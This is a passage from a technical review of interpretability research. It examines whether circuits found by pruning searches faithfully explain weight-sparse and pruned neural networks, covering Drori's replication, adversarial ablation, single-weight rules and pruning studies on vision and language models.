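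The number of possible circuits makes such accidents likely. There are about 2 × 10<sup>57</sup> ways to choose 30 parts out of 1,000. Even if only one choice in 10<sup>50</sup> happened to do the task, about 24 million would work. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, make the same argument about networks with random weights. If a subnetwork does the task with probability $q$ and there are $S$ subnetworks, the chance that none of them works is roughly

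$$(1-q)^S$$

which approaches zero as $S$ grows. They found a subnetwork of a large image classifier with random weights that did as well on ImageNet as a smaller classifier trained in the usual way.

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports a similar result for handwritten digits. The experimenters gave an MNIST classifier random weights, never changed them, and trained only the choice of which ones to delete. Accuracy rose from about 10%, which is chance, to 95.3%, so nearly all of the network's ability came from the search for weights to delete. When the program also scaled up the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, accuracy reached 97.8%, about the same as the 97.7% from ordinary training.

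A trained language model must compute its answers somehow, but a low task loss can't show whether a search for a small circuit found that computation or put together a new one.

### Drori's replication

Drori trained four two-layer language models on two billion tokens of simple English stories. The last column of the table shows the average number of channels that a neuron reads from, calculated by multiplying the number of channels by the share of nonzero weights.

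| Model | Channels | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights | Mean inputs per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 128 | All | 1.4 million | 128 |
| Sparse | 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million | 16 |
| Sparse | 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million | 15 |
| Sparse | 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million | 8 |

There were three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** After "when leo ran to the beach," the model should predict "he".
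- **Two names.** After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", it should predict "him", to match the first name.
- **Question marks.** It should end "why do you want that key" with a question mark and "that is why I want the key" with a full stop.

Drori's search for circuits closely followed the original, with one important change. Nodes that were switched off output zero instead of their average value, because this usually gave much smaller circuits at the same task loss. (A researcher who commented on the post had generally found the opposite in other experiments.)

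The sparse models have a clear advantage in circuit size on the first two tasks and a weak one on question marks. This result is only rough because the models differ in their number of nonzero weights.

The circuits also looked convincing on their own, but several looked less so when compared with the full model. In the two-name circuit, an attention head attends mainly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is, and copies that name's gender to the end. If the first name is female, the copied signal lowers the score of "him". Drori worked this out from activations in the extracted circuit, with the rest of the model switched off.

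### Where the circuits and the model differ

Drori first changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Ordinary stories don't continue like this, so training should not have taught the model this pattern. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" word a probability of over 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

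The threefold difference is somewhat reassuring. Part of the nonsense circuit may also be real, since the model tracks the gender of names and the search only had to connect that information to the wrong words. But the result means that a working circuit of 30 nodes is weak evidence about this model. A nonsense version of each task would be a useful control, showing how large a circuit the search can produce even when the task is meaningless.

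The second problem was that the pronoun circuit lacked the full model's attention pattern. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit includes this head but none of the nodes that direct its attention, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it kept only value nodes that respond almost exclusively to names. In a seven-token prompt, the name gets a seventh of the attention, and the other six tokens add almost nothing to the average.

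Someone who read only the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't search for the name, and might wrongly expect it to lose track of the name in long sentences. Gao and colleagues found a bracket counter that also spreads its attention evenly, but they confirmed that long lists cause errors in the full model too.

Some nodes also changed their meaning after extraction. Drori gives three examples:

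| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, two names | Negative for female names | Positive for male names |
| Attention output, two names | At the last token, shows the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| MLP output, question marks | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | At the last token, does not show whether the sentence is a question |

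The first change is mild, since the node can help distinguish male from female names either way. The other two are more serious, because a person who labelled those nodes from the circuit would assign them functions they don't have in the model.

Finally, a circuit could behave differently from the model on new prompts. For the two-name task, Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two names had different genders. On these prompts, matching the pronoun to the first name gives the same answer as choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

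| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | him |

The sparse model with 3,072 channels chose the right pronoun 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it must mostly use the first rule. The gap between the two figures is consistent with slight use of the second rule as well. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they followed only the second rule.

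Adding same-gender prompts to the search would probably remove this particular error. But a researcher has to think of the alternative rule first, and a more complex task may have many such rules. It is also worrying that the same search on the same model produced circuits with opposite behaviour when only the random start differed.

### Layer normalisation

One reason a few nodes can do so much is that transformers rescale their activations. Layer normalisation divides the values in the residual stream by their typical size. In simplified form, for $n$ channels,

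$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 to the signal for the right answer, for a total of 2. If the typical size of the values is 4, the signal after normalisation is 0.5. Now suppose a circuit keeps only two of the 20 nodes and switches off most of the rest of the model. The signal falls to 0.2, but if the typical size also falls to 0.2, the signal after normalisation doubles to 1. Scaling up the remaining weights had a similar effect in the random MNIST network.

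Drori confirmed that the values entering the last normalisation were smaller in the circuits than in the full model. To remove the effect, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the numbers it divided by when normalising, and used them in the circuit. With the scale frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same task loss.

Freezing the scale did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On the two-name task, it helped circuits from the 3,072-channel model handle same-gender prompts but made circuits from the 1,024-channel model worse. Drori tuned the search settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so lucky or unlucky settings might explain the difference. Drori still thinks researchers should freeze the scale, because otherwise a circuit can get a strong signal from outside its own nodes.

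### What the criticism does and does not cover

Drori writes that the results "only show that the pruning algorithm is flawed" and have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. The algorithm searches for circuits, and a model could have simple circuits that a poor search misses.

However, Gao and colleagues' main evidence for sparse training is that sparse models have smaller circuits, and this finding depends on the same kind of search. Drori therefore suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search so that the circuits it finds satisfy that measure, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

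It is hard to measure how well a circuit describes what the model does. Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was ablated, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on almost all text and had no clear meaning. They may only keep other activations at their usual levels, as a bias does, in which case leaving them out would not be a serious mistake.

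The tests also apply less directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, because those came from models of Python code and the search set unused nodes to their average value instead of zero. Drori now suspects that using averages would have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other prompts wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

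*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that setting parts of a model to zero or to their average value puts the model in an unusual state, so the circuit may show how the remaining parts compensate. Its method instead takes replacement values from a slightly altered prompt, such as one with the gender of a pronoun reversed.

### Similar problems in dense models

Circuits from ordinary dense models can also reproduce a model's correct answers without explaining its behaviour. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. They used GPT-2 and indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

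Four circuits, one found by hand and three by automatic methods, gave the same answer as GPT-2 on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so a circuit that disagreed with a wrong answer gave the right one. The circuits were supposed to explain GPT-2's behaviour, but they did not reproduce most of its mistakes.

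Models tend to make mistakes when they barely prefer one answer to another, and a small disturbance can reverse such a choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers with equally narrow margins, and circuits on this task still agreed less often with the wrong ones. They then added 63 attention components, each a particular head at a particular place in the sentence, to the circuit found by hand. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had left out parts of GPT-2 that help cause its mistakes. The bracket counter in the sparse code model does well by this standard, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict errors.

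A working circuit may also be one of many. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, about as many as expected by chance. Both solved the name task perfectly. The researchers also found a circuit with three edges, and still found good circuits after excluding any one of those edges.

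Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several distinct mechanisms for the task that overlap little, and that researchers should stop describing any one circuit as *the* mechanism. However, removing the first circuit cut accuracy to 46.2%, slightly below chance, even though about 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges were essential to the second circuit, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. In the latter case, it would be another combination that the model does not use by itself.

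Drori expected attribution graphs, a different kind of diagram, to be more faithful, because the method for simplifying them doesn't directly minimise the task loss. But researchers often make these graphs using substitute networks called cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model with a known circuit, these transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The outputs matched, but the explanation didn't show the order of the computation.

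### Random and adversarial ablation

A proposed remedy, which a researcher described in a comment on Drori's post, is to stop switching off all the unused parts together. If two deleted parts cancel each other, restoring only one of them will change the answer and expose the problem. The test can restore parts at random, or a program called an adversary can look for the combination that does the most damage. If $K$ is the set of parts that the circuit keeps, and $m_i$ runs from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on) for each part $i$, the search becomes

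$$\min_K\ \Big(c\,|K| + \max_m\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(m)\Big), \qquad m_i = 1 \text{ for every } i \in K$$

where $c$ is the cost of keeping a part. The adversary can set every other $m_i$ as it likes. A circuit then has to work whatever the unused parts are doing, including when they are all on, as in the full model. The commenter argued that this also makes it unnecessary to freeze layer normalisation.

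In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied the idea to a dense language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 simple pieces, then looked for the pieces that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of "her" from two circuits, one extracted with an adversary and one without.

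| State of the unused pieces | Circuit of 6 pieces | Circuit of 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Partly on, at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Chosen by the adversary | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit does very well on the usual test. It is simple to explain, with one path that carries the gender of "princess" and another that responds to the verb "lost", and it also works for "The lady lost". But it leaves out the pieces that suppress other possible words, so the adversary can make those words more likely, a weakness that random ablation did not reveal.

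A second example shows how an ordinary circuit, with all the unused pieces off, can hide a necessary step. Given the text `< u , v`, the full model predicts a closing `>` with probability 0.547. When Braun and colleagues removed a group of attention pieces from the full model, that probability fell to 0.015. When they removed the same group from the ordinary circuit, the probability stayed at about 1. When they removed it with the adversary setting the unused pieces, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

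It is still an open question how strong the adversary should be. Even the 150-part circuit is incomplete, since the adversary lowers its answer to 0.443. In theory, a strong enough adversary can also break a correct explanation by combining many tiny, meaningless effects. The commenter's group limits this by making the adversary choose one setting for a whole batch of prompts. Braun and colleagues studied a dense model, so their results don't show how large circuits in weight-sparse models would be under the same test. If those circuits grew as much as the pronoun circuit did, from 6 parts to 150, far fewer of them would fit in a readable diagram.

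### Testing one weight at a time

All these tests start from a task or prompt that a researcher chose. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, the July 2026 study whose results for four models appear in the previous section, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead examine when a single weight matters anywhere in ordinary text. For each weight, a language model proposes up to 100 short rules, such as "the current token is a digit", and two scores measure how well each rule works.

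Let $\mathcal{L}_0$ be the model's normal loss and $\mathcal{L}_1$ its loss with the weight deleted. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ be the loss if the weight is present only where the rule applies, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ the loss if it is present only where the rule doesn't apply. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}}{\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}}{\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_0}$$

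Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the loss only to 2.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The rule passes because recovery must be at least 0.75 and the inverse at most 0.25. A rule may cover at most half of all positions, and one that picked half at random would score about 0.5 on both measures and fail.

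The shares given earlier (15.0% and 9.6% for the sparse models, 1.5% and 0.4% for the dense ones) come from the strictest count. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12–31%, without naming the criterion. An earlier abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The higher figures seem to come from looser tests. The strict count requires a rule to hold up on ten new samples of text, since it can pass on one by luck. The percentages also change by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules. The order of the four models stays the same, so the study is better evidence that sparse weights are easier to explain than of how many can be explained.

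The strict count leaves at least 85% of the nonzero weights unexplained, though some of them may still be intelligible. Some have effects too small to measure, and others may fail because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens, not to grammar or meaning. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. No rule about the current token alone could explain it, but a rule that also used the previous eight tokens passed.

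Still, nobody can yet explain a whole sparse model with these rules. If 15% of weights have a reliable rule, a neuron with ten inputs has one or two explained inputs on average. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

In the best cases, a small fan-in could reveal details that a neuron's label would hide. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of these weights treat one-, two- and three-digit numbers separately, which the label "detects numbers" would not show. A neuron in one of Drori's sparse models, which responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered", has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sorted the 20 strongest into five groups, including one that responds to speech verbs and one that suppresses the neuron on verbs such as "thought". The other 66 had effects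 too small to measure on the text they used.

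## Whether pruning a trained model makes it simpler to understand

Most of the evidence so far suggests that pruning alone does not make a trained model simpler to understand. Pruning can make a network's weights fall into clearer groups, but in the most careful test it did not reduce the number of parts behind a decision. Gao and colleagues instead trained their language models with almost all weights at zero, which took a very large amount of compute, far more than pruning an existing dense model does. There would be little reason to train sparse models this way if pruning alone made models simpler to understand.

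### Readability of single units

The first studies looked at units one at a time. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau considered whether pruning might make units easier to read by removing unnecessary weights, make them harder to read by forcing several concepts into the same unit, or make no difference.

"Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks" pruned ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, with a version of the lottery ticket procedure that removes 20% of the remaining weights in each round. It scored the units with network dissection, which compares the region of an image where a unit is most active with regions that people have labelled as a particular colour, texture, object or scene. A unit counts as interpretable if the two regions overlap by more than 5% of their combined area.

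Of the 2,048 units scored, the number that were readable held steady until 16.8% of the weights were left. After that, it declined gradually, as did accuracy. Labels for objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear. When 11% of the weights were left, nearly 80% of the originally readable units were still readable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept, so slightly more than half of the original labels still applied. Some of this change may come from retraining the network almost from the start.

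In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) got a similar result with GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Their score estimates how well someone who has seen example images could predict which new images activate a unit. It barely correlated with the share of weights removed (0.092). But the score was also high for pruned networks that had not been retrained and classified images almost at random. As they point out, a network that mostly distinguishes colours could have very predictable units and still misclassify almost everything.

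Neither score takes connections into account. A unit that has lost 80% of its inputs has fewer connections to trace, even if its label is no clearer.

### Clusters in pruned networks

A network would be easier to take apart if its neurons formed groups with few connections between them, because a person could study one group at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested whether pruned networks have such groups. They treated each network as a graph in which the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight, and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into 12 groups. For groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$, their measure is

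$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the strengths of all the connections at each of its neurons. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it.

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST, then gradually pruned them to 90% sparsity. Any network with uneven weights can be divided into groups to some extent, so they compared each trained network with 50 copies that had the weights within each layer randomly shuffled. The table shows their results, converted to the share of connection strength that leaves the average group.

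| Network | Trained weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, before pruning | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training, after pruning | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary dropout, before pruning | 83.1% | 85.8% |
| Ordinary dropout, after pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% |

Each network in the table was more clustered than all 50 of its shuffled copies. However, most of the fall from 83.5% to 74.0% also appears in the copies, so that part comes from having fewer weights and is little evidence of how training arranged them. The groups also remained far from separate. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, calls the networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

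Dropout roughly tripled the gap between the pruned networks and their shuffled copies. This was unexpected, because a neuron that can't rely on any particular input might spread its weight over many inputs, which would blur the groups.

The groups seem to reflect something the network has learned. Networks trained on random images that they could not learn were no more clustered after pruning than their shuffled copies. In another test, each image contained two narrow digits side by side, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. A network can do this by processing the two halves separately before combining them, and the gap after pruning was 6 percentage points. The gap was only 1 point when both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it.

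The result did not hold for every kind of network. Small convolutional networks were less clustered after pruning than their shuffled copies. A larger one trained on CIFAR-10 was more clustered than its shuffled copies only if its training included dropout.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, then asked whether such groups do distinct jobs. They removed one group's neurons from one layer and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size. Unusually many of the groups were important for accuracy. A single artificial image could also often activate a whole group strongly, which suggests that its neurons detect related patterns. But the groups did not specialise in particular classes, and removing one often affected the classes more evenly than removing a random set did, so finding a cluster in the weights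 doesn't tell a person which decisions it is responsible for.

### Circuits in a pruned vision transformer

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) directly tested the decisions of DeiT-III, a vision transformer. This kind of model cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang pruned it to 70% and 90% sparsity, using either weight magnitude alone or Wanda, which also accounts for the size of each input. Zhang then trained the pruned models for two more epochs, which recovered some of the lost accuracy.

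Fine-tuning changes a model even without pruning, so Zhang also fine-tuned an unpruned copy of the dense model in the same way. One measure, which runs from 0.5 to 1, describes how well single neurons distinguish one class from the others. It fell from 0.853 in the dense model to 0.773 after fine-tuning alone, and to 0.791 after pruning to 70% and fine-tuning. Pruning had therefore slightly offset the loss from fine-tuning, though without the unpruned copy it would have appeared to cause the loss.

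For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a circuit that reproduces the model's decision about whether an image belongs to that class. The search used learned switches and mean ablation, as Gao and colleagues' search did, on 74,160 nodes. Zhang took three precautions:

- The circuit had to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, because a search based on the correct labels would reward a circuit for fixing them.
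- Layer normalisation could not amplify the few signals left in a circuit, the problem that Drori had found. Without this limit, pruned circuits could look smaller than they were.
- Circuits from different models had to reproduce their models equally well, because a less faithful circuit can be smaller.

For the last comparison, Zhang used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

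$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a model answers "alligator" for 10 of 100 images and a circuit never does. They agree on 90 images, but kappa is 0. For each class, Zhang used the faithfulness of the least faithful circuit as the target and trimmed the other models' circuits to the smallest size that still reached it.

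| Model | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Average circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% of nodes |
| Dense, fine-tuned | 81.6% | 0.27 | +0.24 points |
| Wanda, 70% sparse | 80.4% | 0.54 | +0.75 points |
| Magnitude, 70% sparse | 80.3% | 0.48 | +2.12 points |
| Wanda, 90% sparse | 61.5% | 1.03 | +0.72 points |

The modularity gap is the n-cut of the shuffled weights minus that of the real weights, so larger values mean clearer groups. The gap doubled at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90%, as Filan and colleagues' results would suggest. The circuits did not shrink, though small differences between rows mean little because the circuit sizes come from several separate comparisons. Two other Wanda models, which learned to imitate the dense model instead of training on labels, had circuits 0.57 and 0.84 points larger than the dense model's.

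These increases are small, at a few hundred nodes for Wanda and about 1,600 for magnitude pruning. More importantly, none of Zhang's alternative settings gave a clear decrease. The circuits for different classes did not become more separate either. At 90% sparsity, the nodes that nearly all classes share made up a slightly larger part of each circuit.

Some of the growth in circuit size may occur because pruned models lose more accuracy when nodes are frozen. When Zhang froze a random 10% of nodes at their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the fine-tuned 70%-sparse models kept half, and the 90%-sparse models kept almost none. Zhang then repeated the circuit search on 20 classes, giving unused nodes their activations from other images instead of their averages. The 70%-sparse model's circuits were still larger than the dense model's, but the 90%-sparse model's circuits were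 no longer clearly larger.

A circuit with 15% of the nodes has about 11,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read in either the dense or the pruned models. Pruning did not bring this model's circuits closer to being readable, but the experiment did not test how pruning affects circuits that are already small.

### The restoration test

A circuit's size is informative only if the model uses that circuit. To check this, Zhang pruned the dense model to 70% sparsity without fine-tuning and measured how much worse it became at each class. For each class, Zhang then restored only the deleted weights that connect two nodes in that class's dense circuit.

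Restoring the pruned weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, summed over all classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%. Pruning cut accuracy on the American alligator, the class it hurt most, from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in that class's circuit brought it back to 92%.

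This is strong evidence that the dense circuits contain much of what each class depends on. Zhang did not run the test on the pruned models' circuits, so there is less evidence that those circuits are as meaningful.

### Features in pruned language models

Pruning could also simplify a model's activations. Researchers can test this with sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations in more readable units called features. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained them on three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, before and after pruning the models to between 20% and 60% sparsity. They did not fine-tune the pruned models.

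A feature of the original model counted as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match and pointed in nearly the same direction. In Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, 67% of features survived pruning with Wanda and 52% survived magnitude pruning. Rare features survived more often than common ones. After magnitude pruning, 76% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. But surviving features were no more important to the model than the others, since deleting either kind changed its predictions by almost the same amount.

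Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys generic features and preserves specialised ones, but there may be a simpler explanation. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting values shared at most 4% of their features, while the comparisons between dense and pruned models seem to use the same starting values for both autoencoders. A feature that is rarely active changes little during training, so it could match its counterpart in the other autoencoder mainly because both stayed close to where they began. Repeating the comparisons with different starting values would test this explanation.

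Pruning also badly damaged some of the models. Gemma 3's perplexity was 64 before pruning, 333 after magnitude pruning to 30% sparsity and 822 after Wanda. New autoencoders fit its activations better as Wanda removed more weights, but this is weak evidence of simplification because the fit was best at 60% sparsity, where perplexity was above 110,000 and the model no longer worked. In Llama 3.2, the fit became worse after pruning.

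The study is more useful for people who already have an autoencoder for a dense model. An existing one for Gemma 3 left 1.1% of the variation in the dense model's activations unexplained, and this rose to only 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights. The autoencoder can therefore still describe the pruned model's activations, though this doesn't show that the pruned model is easier to understand.

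### Rewriting trained weights as sparse factors

Yan and colleagues also started from trained dense models, but they got smaller circuits than rival methods did by rewriting each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. In GPT-2, they replaced one matrix this way and compared the sparse factors with a transcoder, a type of substitute network. When the model predicted text about equally well with either replacement, the sparse factors needed fewer connections to preserve its performance on each of four tasks.

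To check that the benefit came from sparsity, they also split the matrix into dense factors that reproduce it exactly. Circuits built from the dense factors had more connections than those built from the sparse ones. This is partly a result of counting connections, because each unit between two dense factors connects to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs. The sparse units weren't easy to draw either. If the matrix had about 770 of them, as in another of the paper's experiments, each would have about 1,500 connections on average at 50% sparsity.

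Some of the units did have recognisable meanings. Yan and colleagues examined six units that ranked highly on a number-comparison task, and four of them also responded to numbers, quantities or measurements in ordinary text.

### Why late pruning and sparse training give different results

Part of the contrast with weight-sparse language models comes from what researchers count. Gao and colleagues reported a 16-fold reduction in connections. Zhang's pruned circuits also had fewer weights than the dense ones, about a third as many at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, which is roughly what deleting weights everywhere would produce, but the number of nodes did not fall. However, Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in weight-sparse models on two of three tasks, so the choice of what to count can't explain the whole difference. Nobody appears to have applied all of Zhang's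 precautions to a weight-sparse language model, which would make the comparison fairer.

Zhang's models were also much less sparse. A neuron that reads from 768 channels keeps 230 inputs at 70% sparsity and 77 at 90%, compared with 8 to 16 on average in Drori's sparse models. With 77 inputs, a neuron can still combine concepts that are spread over many other neurons. But circuits did not shrink between 70% and 90% sparsity, which suggests that mild sparsity was not the only problem. Pruning this model much further would be useless, since it had already lost 22 points of accuracy at 90%.

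Another difference is width. Gao and colleagues' circuits shrank when they widened a model without adding nonzero weights, which gives each nonzero weight more possible positions. Specifying which 1 million weights are nonzero takes about 4.7 million bits with 10 million positions and 11.4 million bits with a billion. Pruning a finished model leaves it with the same neurons and fewer nonzero weights, so it has less freedom than before.

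The difference in tasks seems less important. Gao and colleagues used tasks that required a simple choice between two tokens, whereas Zhang's circuits had to distinguish one kind of object from 999 others. This could explain why Zhang's circuits were large, but not why pruning didn't make them smaller.

Zhang's own hypothesis concerns timing. Training under a sparsity limit can organise a computation around the few available connections, while pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Two other studies suggest that a finished model can still reorganise if training continues with pressure towards smaller circuits:

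- *MINAR* (2026) studied a network that had learned the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a method for finding shortest paths. The network soon worked on new cases, and further training with an $L^1$ penalty then shrank the smallest circuit that could do the task.
- *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains an existing model to concentrate one behaviour in a smaller circuit. It keeps each round of cuts only if the behaviour and the model's general predictions stay within set limits, and otherwise restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

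How easy a pruned network is to understand may therefore depend on whether it keeps learning under pressure to use fewer parts, rather than on whether sparsity comes early or late. Zhang's models had only two epochs to adapt, with a low learning rate and a fixed set of connections. But more retraining may not be enough by itself. Frankle and Bau retrained their networks almost from the start after each round of pruning, and the units were still no easier to interpret. Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer from scratch with sparse weights, which would test the effect of timing without changing the width.

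### What targeted dropout would change

No published study has compared circuits in networks trained with targeted dropout, so its effect on them can only be inferred. The main difference would be timing, because the network would start to reorganise around its large weights before the small ones were deleted, especially with the ramping version. If Zhang's hypothesis is right, the network's circuits should be smaller than those of a dense network pruned afterwards.

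Targeted dropout could also make higher sparsity practical, at least on easy tasks. It doesn't widen the network, although a researcher could start with a wider one. Like magnitude pruning, it ranks weights only by size, so it doesn't reward a network for keeping different decisions separate.

Filan and colleagues found that ordinary dropout made pruned networks more clustered, which is a small reason for optimism. But ordinary dropout disturbs every neuron equally, and Zhang's results show that clusters can become clearer without circuits becoming smaller.

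A network trained with parts missing may lose less accuracy when a circuit search freezes some of its nodes. Its circuits could then look smaller even if the full network's computation were just as complicated. To control for this, the experiment would also need to include a densely trained network pruned to the same sparsity and, ideally, one trained with ordinary dropout, and to measure how much accuracy each network keeps when random nodes are frozen.
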